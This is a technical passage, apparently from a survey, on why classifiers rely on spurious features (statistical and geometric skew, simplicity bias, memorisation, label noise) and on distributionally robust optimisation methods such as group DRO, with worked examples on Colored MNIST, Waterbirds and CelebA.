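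$$w_{\text{inv}}=\eta,\qquad w_{\text{sp}}=\eta B\,(qB^0-(1-q)B^0)=\eta B(2q-1).$$

The margin of a conflicting point is then

$$w_{\text{inv}}-Bw_{\text{sp}}=\eta\,\big(1-B^2(2q-1)\big).$$

The classifier gets conflicting points wrong when $B^2(2q-1)$ exceeds 1. At $q=0.9$, the margin on these points is $0.2\eta$ (correct) for $B=1$ and $-2.2\eta$ (incorrect) for $B=2$. With log loss, both weights are half as large, but the condition is the same. A spurious feature twice as large as the invariant one therefore causes errors after the first step whenever the agreement rate exceeds 0.625, even though the invariant feature alone would be enough.

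Later steps correct these errors, because misclassified points have the highest loss and so the strongest influence on the weights. But the spurious weight shrinks very slowly relative to the invariant one. For $B=1$ and very small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the equations exactly:

$$\frac{w_{\text{sp}}(t)}{w_{\text{inv}}(t)}=\frac{\ln(1+2qt)-\ln(1+2(1-q)t)}{\ln(1+2qt)+\ln(1+2(1-q)t)}.$$

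Here $t$ is the step size times the number of steps, so with a step size of 0.001, $t=100$ takes 100,000 steps. The formula gives these ratios:

| Training time $t$ | $q=0.6$ | $q=0.9$ | $q=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Once $t$ is large, halving the ratio takes roughly the square of the training time. The general theorem covers any of the easy problems in which the invariant feature has the same distribution among aligned and conflicting training examples:

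$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{1+q}{1+\sqrt{q(1-q)}}}{\ln t}\right)\le\frac{w_{\text{sp}}(t)\,B}{|w_{\text{inv}}(t)\cdot x_{\text{inv}}|}\le O\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}{\ln t}\right).$$

The symbols $\Omega$ and $O$ mean "at least" and "at most", up to constant factors. The ratio falls only as fast as $1/\ln t$, and it falls from a higher level when the agreement rate is higher. At $q=0.5$ both bounds are zero. (The paper's separate bound for log loss in the four-point problem has the fraction $q/(1-q)$ upside down.)

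A ratio below 1 causes no errors on the original four points. The leftover weight does harm when a test example is harder to recognise than the training examples or has a stronger spurious feature.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this cause without geometric skew by duplicating examples, which changes the balance of the data but not its geometry. They made two versions of each of 30,000 MNIST images, one with an aligned spurious channel and one with a conflicting channel. They then copied the aligned images until there were ten for every conflicting one, enlarging the set from 60,000 to 330,000. For CIFAR-10, they combined each of 5,000 photographs with all ten line patterns, then raised the total from 50,000 to 455,000 by the same kind of copying. In both cases, the network trained on the unbalanced set was more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature. But even the network trained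 on the balanced CIFAR-10 set was not fully robust, and the researchers suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

### Stronger and simpler features

One cause is that a network learns some features sooner than others. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses this in a two-layer network whose neurons cube their inputs. In each image, one patch contains the invariant feature with strength $\beta_c$, another contains the spurious feature with strength $\beta_s$, and the rest are noise. The spurious feature agrees with the label at rate $q$.

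Early in training, the network's response $x$ to either feature grows according to

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta A x_t^2,$$

where, leaving out slowly varying factors, $A$ is at least $\beta_s^3(2q-1)$ for the spurious feature and at most $\beta_c^3$ for the invariant one. Because growth depends on the square of $x$, a modest lead soon becomes a very large one. Suppose that $\beta_s=1$, $\beta_c=0.9$ and $q=0.95$, so that these limits are 0.9 and 0.729. If both responses start equal and grow at these rates in small steps, the response to the spurious feature will have grown a hundredfold by the time the response to the invariant feature has grown about fivefold.

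The network learns the spurious feature first when $\beta_c^3<\beta_s^3(2q-1)$. At an agreement rate of 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the spurious feature needs to be only about 4% stronger than the invariant feature. At 0.6, it needs to be about 71% stronger. Deng and colleagues prove that when the spurious feature is much stronger, the network soon relies on it alone, with an accuracy of $q$ on average and 0 in the worst group. This result covers an early period of training, so the network could still learn the invariant feature later. If the invariant feature is stronger, the network learns it first even from unbalanced data. In a balanced training set, the initial pull towards the spurious feature is zero.

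In this model, a feature's strength stands for whatever makes it easy to learn, including simplicity. This fits ERM's success on the versions of Colored MNIST in which colour was the invariant feature. The tendency to learn simple features first, often called simplicity bias, does harm only when the simple feature's correlation with the label changes.

### Memorised examples and wrong labels

If a network relied only on the background, its errors on conflicting examples would keep the training loss high and push it towards the invariant feature. A network with enough parameters to fit any labels can instead lower the loss by memorising the conflicting examples, using details unique to each image.

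Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated this cause with two simulations. In both, the spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and was scaled up fivefold. In the first, the inputs contained only the spurious and invariant features. The classifier first used the spurious feature, then moved to the invariant one to fix its remaining errors, and did well on new conflicting examples. In the second, each input also contained its own random noise. The classifier used that noise to fit the conflicting training examples, reached zero training loss, and failed on new conflicting examples.

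Bayat and colleagues prove two results for linear classifiers as the number of examples grows. Without the noise, the classifier relies only on the invariant feature. If the noise has enough dimensions and the spurious feature is strong enough, the classifier follows the spurious feature on every new example, although it still labels every training example correctly.

They also looked for memorisation on Waterbirds. An example's self-influence is how much the model's probability for the correct label drops when that example is left out of training. In an ERM network, estimated self-influence was higher for conflicting examples than for aligned ones. A training method they designed to counter memorisation made the scores similar and raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1%. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because the method also changes how much each example counts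 in training.

Memorisation is not always harmful. In a regression example by Bayat and colleagues, a model fitted every noisy training value and still stayed close to the true function elsewhere. With ten times as much random noise in the inputs, the model again reached zero training loss but learned the function only in part, so training loss does not distinguish the two cases.

Qiao and Low (2024) argue in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that wrong labels make memorisation more damaging. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the labels is flipped at random ($\eta$ no longer stands for the step size), and the spurious feature agrees with the original labels at rate $q$. Unlike colour in Colored MNIST, the spurious feature then carries no information about which labels were flipped. A rule based on the invariant feature is wrong on a share $\eta$ of the training examples, and a rule based on the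 spurious feature is wrong on $(1-q)(1-\eta)+q\eta$. The difference is $(1-q)(1-2\eta)$. For 1,000 examples with $q=0.99$ and no wrong labels, the spurious rule leaves 10 more examples to memorise than the invariant rule. With 25% of the labels wrong, the spurious rule leaves 255 and the invariant rule 250, so the difference shrinks to 5.

Qiao and Low's theorem weighs this disadvantage against the cost of using each feature. Let $a$ be the norm of the weights that the first rule puts on the invariant feature, $b$ the norm that the second puts on the spurious feature, and $C$ the average cost of memorising an example. If

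$$a^2-b^2\ \ge\ n(1-q)(1-2\eta)\,C,$$

then with high probability the spurious classifier has a total norm no larger than that of the invariant one. Gradient descent favours solutions with a small norm, so it tends towards the spurious classifier. Wrong labels and a higher agreement rate both make the condition easier to meet, while more data makes it harder.

To test this, Qiao and Low trained linear classifiers on 1,000 examples with 3,000 irrelevant features and an agreement rate of 0.99. With clean labels, the classifiers were almost perfect on new conflicting examples. As they flipped more labels, errors rose much faster on conflicting examples than on aligned ones. More data reduced the errors. The success with clean labels shows that overparameterisation, having far more parameters than the data require, does not cause failure by itself. Bayat and colleagues' classifier failed without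 any wrong labels, but its spurious feature was five times larger.

The evidence from real images is less clear. When Qiao and Low flipped 10% of the training labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. The starting figures are high because these ERM models gave the four groups equal weight. Worst-group accuracy alone does not show how much of the fall came from greater reliance on the spurious feature. Methods that resist wrong labels in simulations did no better overall. Qiao and Low suggest that networks already trained on other images need fewer steps and so memorise less. They add that the spurious feature may not always be easier to learn, since gender in CelebA could be harder than hair colour.

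### Attraction, switching and failure

A model can give some weight to a spurious feature without following it, and can follow it without failing on new data. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out when each of these happens. The model has one invariant and one spurious feature, both equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and a linear classifier trained with log loss and a penalty on large weights. Li uses correlations, which equal $2q-1$. In terms of agreement rates, with $s$ for the accuracy of the invariant feature, the conditions are:

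| What happens | Condition |
|---|---|
| Training pulls the spurious weight above zero | $q_{\text{train}}>0.5$ |
| The classifier switches to the spurious feature | $q_{\text{train}}>s$ |
| After the switch, it does worse than the invariant rule | $q_{\text{test}}<s$ |
| After the switch, it does worse than chance | $q_{\text{test}}<0.5$ |

If the invariant feature perfectly predicts the label, $s=1$ and the switch never happens. The spurious weight is positive but always smaller than the invariant one, so the classifier makes no errors at any agreement rate. A reversal lowers its margins and raises its loss but doesn't change its predictions.

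In Li's simulation, a classifier that relies on the spurious feature does not always fail. The invariant feature predicted the label correctly 77.5% of the time, and the spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time in training, so classifiers trained on enough data followed the spurious feature. If that agreement falls to 35% at test, such a classifier has an error of 65%, compared with 22.5% for the invariant rule. If it falls to 85%, the error is 15%. The classifier is the same in both cases, so inspecting it cannot show which will occur.

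The guarantee for a perfect invariant feature depends on both features having the same size. If the spurious feature had size $B=2$, a heavy penalty would keep the weights small and close to the direction of the first gradient step, and the classifier would get conflicting examples wrong at any agreement rate above 0.625. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend weight decay, a penalty of the same kind, as a remedy for statistical skew because it speeds up convergence to the max-margin classifier, but a strong penalty can preserve the error it is meant to remove.

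### Checks on a trained model

Diagnosis starts with new examples whose spurious feature is known. The gap between accuracy on aligned and on conflicting examples measures how much the model relies on that feature. Changing one thing at a time and measuring the gap again helps to identify the cause:

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the spurious feature, retrain, and test on new data from the training environments | Accuracy falls clearly | The feature adds information that the model cannot get elsewhere |
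| Copy conflicting examples until they are as common as aligned ones, and retrain | The gap closes | Statistical skew |
| Add new conflicting examples instead of copies | The gap closes, although copies did not close it | Geometric skew or memorisation |
| Compare conflicting examples from the training set with new ones | Accuracy is high on the first and low on the second | Memorisation |
| Make the spurious feature fainter in training and test data without changing how often it agrees with the label | The gap shrinks | The feature was too strong or too easy to learn |
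| Correct wrong labels and retrain | The gap shrinks | Label noise |

Copying is informative because it leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. If the gap remains after copying, the slow unlearning of an imbalance cannot be the whole explanation. In a linear model, fitting only the invariant features to larger and larger subsets then tests directly for geometric skew, since the required norm should keep rising if there is skew. For networks, Nagarajan and colleagues use a rougher measure, which is how far the weights move from their starting values before the network fits the data.

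Memorisation and geometric skew are harder to separate, because the network's ability to memorise a few examples easily is one reason why fitting a small group takes so little norm. High self-influence among conflicting examples suggests memorisation. So does a large drop in accuracy from conflicting training examples to new conflicting examples, as in the Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues.

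Fading the spurious feature is the least specific check, because the feature's size also affects both kinds of skew. This check is more informative on a training set with equal numbers of distinct aligned and conflicting examples, where neither skew should be present. Tracking accuracy by group during the first passes through the original data also helps. If the network gets aligned examples right long before conflicting ones, it learned the spurious feature first.

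## Choosing the test conditions to guard against

An engineer who knows which spurious feature a model relies on can try worst-case training, or distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), but must choose an uncertainty set, which is the set of test distributions to guard against. If the model's highest expected loss over that set is 0.4, its loss may still exceed 0.4 under distributions outside the set, so a set that leaves out the reversal may give no protection against it. On Colored MNIST, the choice of set determines whether the model relies on colour or shape.

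### Four uncertainty sets

Here $P$ is the training distribution, $P_e$ the distribution in environment $e$, and $P_g$ the distribution within group $g$. In the last three sets, the weights add up to 1.

| Uncertainty set | Distributions in it | What the training examples need besides class labels |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence ball | Every $Q$ with $D_f(Q\Vert P)\le\rho$ | Nothing |
| Mixtures of environments | $\sum_e\lambda_eP_e$ with $\lambda_e\ge0$ | Environment labels |
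| Mixtures of groups | $\sum_g\beta_gP_g$ with $\beta_g\ge0$ | Labels for the spurious feature |
| Extrapolated combinations of environments | $\sum_e\lambda_eP_e$ with $\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}<0$ | Environment labels |

A divergence ball contains every distribution $Q$ within a radius $\rho$ of the training distribution $P$. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) measures the distance by $D_f(Q\Vert P)=\mathbb{E}_P[f(Q/P)]$, where $Q/P$ is the factor by which $Q$ makes an example more or less common, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The choice $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ gives the $\chi^2$ divergence.

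Extrapolated combinations come from Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. A negative weight subtracts part of one environment from another, which continues the difference between them beyond the range seen in training. For $m$ environments, the highest loss over this set is

$$(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R^e(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_e R^e(\theta).$$

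With $\lambda_{\min}=0$, this is the loss in the worst environment, as for ordinary mixtures. With two environments and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, it is twice the higher loss, minus the lower one.

### The minimax predictor on Colored MNIST

Mixtures of the two training environments have agreement rates between 0.8 and 0.9. At a rate of 0.8, colour favours its label by 4 to 1 and shape by 3 to 1. The predictor with the lowest log loss at that rate gives a probability of $12/13\approx0.923$ to the label on which both cues agree. When they disagree, it gives the colour's label $4/7\approx0.571$. Its average loss is 0.200 on aligned examples and 1.277 on conflicting ones, so at agreement rate $q$ it is

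$$L(q)=0.200\,q+1.277\,(1-q).$$

This predictor's log loss is 0.415 at $q=0.8$ and 0.308 at $q=0.9$. It is the minimax predictor because its loss never exceeds 0.415 within the range, and no predictor has a lower loss than that at $q=0.8$. Its predictions still follow colour. Under reversal its accuracy is 10%, the same as for the empirical risk minimisation (ERM) predictor, and its log loss is 1.169 instead of 1.381. A predictor that uses shape alone has a loss of 0.562 in both training environments, so worst-case training over these environments does not select it.

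In any range of agreement rates above 0.5, the minimax predictor is the one fitted at the lowest rate, where colour is least informative. If the training environments had rates of 0.7 and 0.9, it would be the one fitted at 0.7. At that rate colour is right only 70% of the time, less often than shape, so the predictor follows shape when the cues disagree and is right 75% of the time at every agreement rate. ERM would still follow colour, because the pooled rate is 0.8. However, the minimax predictor's confidence depends on colour, and under reversal its log loss is 0.887, worse than the 0.693 of a model that gives each label a probability of one half.

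Guarding against every mixture of the four groups defined by label and colour leads to a predictor that ignores colour. One of these mixtures has a quarter of its examples from each group, so colour carries no information in it. The lowest attainable log loss on that mixture is 0.562, and only the shape predictor reaches it. The shape predictor has the same loss in every group, so its loss is 0.562 on every other mixture too. A trained network comes close to this result. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports that group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% on Colored MNIST, against 3.4% for ERM.

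The success of this set depends on knowing that colour is the feature to distrust. By the same argument, defining groups by label and shape would lead to a predictor that uses colour alone. That predictor would be right on 85% of each group in training, but on only 10% of the images after a reversal.

Extrapolation can also stop the predictor from using colour when the training environments keep their original agreement rates of 0.8 and 0.9. The lowest agreement rate in the extrapolated set is $0.8+0.1\lambda_{\min}$, so $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ reaches 0.7 and $\lambda_{\min}=-3$ reaches 0.5. Neither set includes the reversed rate of 0.1, but reaching 0.5 is enough in this problem because the shape predictor's loss is the same at every rate.

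| Set | Agreement rates in the set | Highest log loss in the set | Log loss under reversal | Accuracy under reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training data only (ERM) | 0.85 | 0.354 | 1.381 | 10% |
| Mixtures of environments at 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.415 | 1.169 | 10% |
| Mixtures of environments at 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.887 | 75% |
| Extrapolated from 0.8 and 0.9, $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.887 | 75% |
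| Extrapolated from 0.8 and 0.9, $\lambda_{\min}=-3$ | 0.5 to 1.2 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 75% |
| Mixtures of the four groups | 0 to 1 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 75% |

An agreement rate of 1.2 is impossible, since it would require a negative number of conflicting examples. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their set can contain negative probabilities. In their example with four environments, one binary feature has a probability of 0.4 or 0.6 and another has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. At $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$ the set extends to probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for the first feature, which are reasonable, and to $-0.7$ and 1.7 for the second. Negative weights can also make the objective non-convex where the original losses were convex, which may make it harder to optimise.

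Krueger and colleagues also tested ordinary mixtures of the environments at 0.8 and 0.9. Worst-case training reached 88.9% accuracy in training and 22.3% under reversal, while ERM reached 87.4% and 17.1%. The gain of about five points under reversal is close to the reported uncertainty of 4.6 points. The calculation predicts that both methods follow colour.

### Worst-case training as reweighting

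The small gain has a general explanation. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, a solution of worst-case training over a finite set of environments is also a stationary point of a weighted average of their losses. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so small changes to the parameters neither raise nor lower the average to first order. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, drop one of the conditions and require only that each expected loss be differentiable. If $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the worst-case objective, there are weights $\lambda_e\ge0$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

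$$\sum_e\lambda_e\nabla R^e(\theta^*)=0.$$

To see why, suppose no such weights exist. Then some small change to the parameters lowers the loss in every environment, and therefore lowers the highest loss. This contradicts the assumption that $\theta^*$ is a local minimum.

On Colored MNIST, the minimax predictor for the two environments puts all the weight on the one where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time. Any other weighting gives an agreement rate between 80% and 90%, so no weighting can favour shape. Extrapolated combinations can fall outside this range because they allow negative weights. With four groups instead of two environments, the weights are a quarter each, although examples whose colour conflicts with the label make up only 15% of the training data.

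If the losses are convex, a worst-case solution also minimises the weighted average, because every stationary point is then a global minimum. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so this can fail for them. Słowik and Bottou give the example of two losses, $\tanh(1+w)+\varepsilon w^2$ and $\tanh(1-w)+\varepsilon w^2$ with a small $\varepsilon$. Their maximum is lowest at $w=0$, but their equal-weight average has a local maximum there, so training on the average would move away from the worst-case solution. Słowik and Bottou suspect that this problem is uncommon in very large networks, but say that more evidence is needed. If the set contains infinitely many distributions, the theorem also requires that almost all their probability lie in one bounded region, and that the gradients be bounded and change smoothly.

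### A regression in which mixtures make no difference

Arjovsky and colleagues' regression example shows how little an ordinary mixture can achieve. As before, $y=x_1+\varepsilon_1$ and the spurious feature is $x_2=y+\varepsilon_2$, where $x_1$ and $\varepsilon_1$ have variance $v$ (10 or 20 in training) and $\varepsilon_2$ has variance 1. A rule that predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ has an expected squared error of

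$$v\big[(1-w_1-w_2)^2+(1-w_2)^2\big]+w_2^2.$$

For any weights, this error is at least as high at $v=20$ as at $v=10$. The minimax rule is therefore the least-squares fit at $v=20$, with weights of $1/21$ on the cause and $20/21$ on the spurious feature. The invariant rule uses only $x_1$, with a weight of 1. The last column of the table shows the results when the spurious feature changes sign, so that $x_2=-y+\varepsilon_2$.

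| Rule | Error at $v=10$ | Error at $v=20$ | Error at $v=20$, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on both environments | 0.92 | 0.96 | 146 |
| Minimax over both environments | 0.93 | 0.95 | 150 |
| Invariant | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Worst-case training does slightly better than ERM in the noisier environment and slightly worse under reversal. Every mixture of the two environments has an average $v$ between 10 and 20, so the spurious feature gets a weight between $10/11$ and $20/21$. Even without a reversal, the minimax rule does worse than the invariant rule once $v$ falls below about 0.91, because $x_2$ is then a noisier measure of the label than $x_1$.

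Extrapolation worsens the reliance on the spurious feature in this example. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the set extends to $v=30$, and the weight on that feature rises to $30/31$. In the limit of unbounded extrapolation, the errors at $v=10$ and $v=20$ must be equal, and the only rule that makes them equal copies $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$. The two environments here differ in their noise, so extrapolation adds conditions with more noise, whereas the Colored MNIST environments differ in how often colour agrees with the label. Krueger and colleagues likewise found that their method did poorly on regression tasks where label noise varied between environments.

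Worst-case training leads to the invariant rule if its set of environments includes the reversal. Suppose someone adds a third environment with $v=20$ and the sign reversed. In an equal mixture of this environment and the original one at $v=20$, $x_2$ is uncorrelated with the label and its cause. So the best linear rule for the mixture is the invariant one, which has an error of 20 there and no more than 20 in any of the three environments. But if the reversal never happens, this protection raises the error at $v=20$ from 0.95 to 20. Someone who chooses the larger set must think the reversal plausible enough to justify that increase.

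### Sets that are too wide

It might seem safer to use a divergence ball large enough to include any likely reversal. On Colored MNIST this would ruin the predictor. Moving from the pooled agreement rate of 0.85 to a rate of $q$ gives a $\chi^2$ divergence of

$$\frac{(q-0.85)^2}{2\times0.85\times0.15},$$

so the ball needs a radius of about 0.48 to include $q=0.5$ and 2.21 to include the reversal at $q=0.1$. But it also includes every other change of the same size. At a radius of 0.48, some distributions in the ball have a misleading shape in 67% of images, compared with 25% in training. At 0.65, the ball includes a distribution in which shape and colour together carry no information about the label. No predictor can have a log loss below 0.693 there, and the minimax predictor gives both labels a probability of one half on every image. A ball that contains the reversal is more than three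 times that size.

A smaller ball does not help either. When the cues disagree in the training data, colour predicts the label correctly about 65% of the time. The worst-case distribution moves this figure towards 50%. Moving it below 50% would need a larger divergence and would make the images easier to classify again, by shape. So at any radius, the minimax predictor either follows colour or favours neither cue. The ball treats both cues alike, so it cannot encode the assumption that colour may reverse while shape stays reliable.

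Duchi and Namkoong give a formula that shows which examples a ball emphasises. For the $\chi^2$ divergence, the highest expected loss is

$$\min_\eta\left\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}+\eta\right\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. Only examples with a loss above the threshold $\eta$ contribute to the expectation. On Colored MNIST, the ERM predictor has its highest loss on images where both cues are wrong, and neither cue can correct those errors. Where labels are clean, conflicting examples are more likely to have the highest losses, so emphasising them makes more sense. Duchi and Namkoong do report better results on hard subpopulations in several experiments. But they leave the choice of $f$ and $\rho$ as an open question. As a rule of thumb, they suggest dividing the training data into validation sets that differ from one another,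 for example by label, and choosing the values that do well across them.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, warn that sets of this general kind can emphasise implausible distributions. A divergence ball can also be too narrow. Jo and colleagues point out that a ball built around a finite training set can only reweight the examples in it. Increasing the radius will not add a picture of a cow on sand if the training set has none.

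### Groups that miss the correlation

Mixtures of groups avoid these problems only if the groups separate aligned examples from conflicting ones. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of equal size and a spurious feature with values 0 and 1. In one group, the label is always 1 when the feature is 1, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when the feature is 0. In the other group, the label is always 0 when the feature is 0, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when the feature is 1. If both feature values are equally common in each group, both groups have an agreement rate of 0.75, and so does every mixture of them. Group DRO therefore cannot weaken the correlation by changing the group weights. The training environments of Colored MNIST have a similar defect, because each contains aligned and conflicting examples in fixed proportions.

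Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on three datasets. For CelebA, they deliberately drew two bad groups, one in which all the men had dark hair and one in which all the women did. For MultiNLI, they mixed sentence pairs with different negation words and labels. For tweets labelled as normal, spam, abusive or hateful, they made a more natural mistake by grouping the tweets by dialect, as predicted by a classifier, and ignoring the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, always measured over groups defined by both label and spurious feature.

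| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, correct groups | Group DRO, misdrawn groups | Extra weights within misdrawn groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

Group DRO did about as well as ERM when the groups were drawn incorrectly. When the researchers instead clustered the tweets automatically by meaning into eight groups, group DRO reached 32.8%, slightly below ERM.

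The last column shows a remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose. They enlarge the set by letting the weights of individual examples vary within each group, between a lower and an upper limit. Training can then emphasise conflicting examples even if they share a group with aligned ones. This recovers much of the lost accuracy, but with misdrawn groups, average accuracy on CelebA was 89.3%, compared with 95.8% for group DRO. The researchers also chose their models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with the correct groups, so the remedy still needed some correct group labels.

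### Shifts within a group

Even well-drawn groups leave a gap, because group DRO assumes that each group looks the same at test time as in training. This is a risky assumption for a small group, whose few examples may not represent it well. Jo and colleagues address it with a nested set, which allows both the proportions of the groups and the distribution within each group to change:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_g\beta_gQ_g:\ \beta_g\ge0,\ \sum_g\beta_g=1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\epsilon_g\Big\}.$$

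The distance $W_\infty$ is a form of Wasserstein distance. Roughly, the condition means that one can turn $P_g$ into $Q_g$ without moving any example farther than $\epsilon_g$. Unlike a divergence ball, this set can include distributions with inputs that never appeared in training. Jo and colleagues measure distance in the output of the network's second-to-last layer, so that a small move should correspond to a change in meaning rather than in a few pixels. They do not allow labels to change. In practice, they minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss. They replace each example's features with the features within $\epsilon_g$ that give the highest loss, then give the groups their worst-case weights.

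The radius for group $g$ is $\epsilon_g=\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so a group of 100 examples has ten times the radius of a group of 10,000. Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives ordinary group DRO.

To test the nested set, Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group in three datasets between training and testing. On Colored MNIST they rotated its test images by 90 degrees. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds at test time. On CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses at test time. Worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

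| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Nested set, original | Group DRO, shifted | Nested set, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.1% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The two sets did about equally well on the original data. The clearest difference is on the shifted CelebA data, where the nested set scored 12 points higher, though still 18 points below its score on the original data. On Colored MNIST, group DRO's result varied by 8.2 points between runs, so its disadvantage there is uncertain. On Waterbirds, wrong labels in the original data make accuracy seem to rise after the shift. With corrected labels, group DRO scored 94.1% and the nested set 95.1% before the shift, and both lost accuracy after it.

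The nested set still requires the right groups, and choosing its radius $\epsilon$ means making another assumption about the test conditions. Jo and colleagues give a procedure for choosing $\epsilon$ from the data, but a small distance in a network's features may not match the changes that occur in use.

### Conditions of unequal difficulty

A set can contain only plausible conditions and still produce a poor model if one of them is much harder than the rest. Słowik and Bottou describe a case in which some of the data come from bad cameras. The loss on those pictures is high whatever the model does, so worst-case training concentrates on them. It may gain a little accuracy there and lose a great deal everywhere else. One correction is to subtract a constant $r_e$ from the loss in each environment and minimise

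$$\max_e\big\{R^e(\theta)-r_e\big\}.$$

If $r_e$ is the lowest loss that a model trained for environment $e$ alone can reach, the objective becomes minimax regret, which compares each loss with that minimum. This correction does not add the reversal to a set of environments that lacks it. In the regression example, the solution is still a weighted fit to the environments at $v=10$ and $v=20$ for any values of $r_e$, so the spurious feature keeps a weight of at least $10/11$.

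Słowik and Bottou recommend training a separate model on each subpopulation before any worst-case training. If a model performs unacceptably even on the subpopulation it was trained on, the engineer should look for the cause, such as too little data or an unsuitable model, because distributionally robust optimization (DRO) will not fix it. Słowik and Bottou also recommend checking, after a trial deployment, whether the examples with the lowest accuracy reveal a subpopulation that was left out. If they do, the engineer should add it and train again.

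## Training for the worst group when groups are labelled

When every training example has a group label, and the groups separate examples that follow the spurious correlation from those that conflict with it, worst-case training means minimising the highest group loss. Group DRO does this with an algorithm only slightly more complicated than ordinary training. However, it helps large networks little unless something stops them from fitting the training data perfectly, and some simpler methods do nearly as well.

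### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues give each group $g$ a weight $\beta_g$. With $m$ groups, every weight starts at $1/m$. Each round then has five steps:

1. Draw a group $g$ at random, with the same probability for every group.
2. Draw a training example $(x,y)$ from that group and compute its loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply the group's weight $\beta_g$ by $e^{\eta_\beta\ell}$.
4. Divide all $m$ weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
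5. Update the model: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,\beta_g\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

The constants $\eta_\beta$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Without the factor $\beta_g$, the last step would be ordinary gradient descent on one example at a time. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches.

A two-round example on Waterbirds shows how the weights move, with $\eta_\beta=0.5$ chosen to be large enough to make the changes visible. If the first round draws a waterbird on land and the network gives the right label a probability of 0.2, the loss is $-\ln0.2\approx1.61$, so the group's weight rises from 0.25 to $0.25\times e^{0.80}\approx0.559$. The four weights now add up to 1.309, and dividing by this sum gives 0.427 for waterbirds on land and 0.191 for each other group. If the second round draws a landbird on land and the network gives the right label a probability of 0.95,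 the loss is only 0.051, which multiplies that group's weight by 1.026 before normalisation.

| Weight | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After the first round | 0.427 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| After the second round | 0.425 | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.190 |

The second picture hardly changes the network either. With log loss, the size of an example's gradient with respect to the network's score is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network gives the right label. After weighting, that size is $0.427\times0.8\approx0.34$ for the first picture and $0.195\times0.05\approx0.01$ for the second.

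Small differences in loss add up over many rounds. If one group's loss is 0.5 higher than another's on average and $\eta_\beta=0.01$, the ratio of their weights grows to about 1.6 after 100 draws from each group, and to about 148 after 1,000. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. The training time of their gradual version is within 5% of that of ordinary training.

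For convex losses they also prove that the algorithm converges. If one averages the parameters over $T$ rounds, the expected difference between the highest group loss and the lowest attainable value is at most

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\ln m)}{T}},$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. If all three equal 1, bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes about 153,000 rounds for four groups and about 85 million for 64. The guarantee does not cover neural networks.

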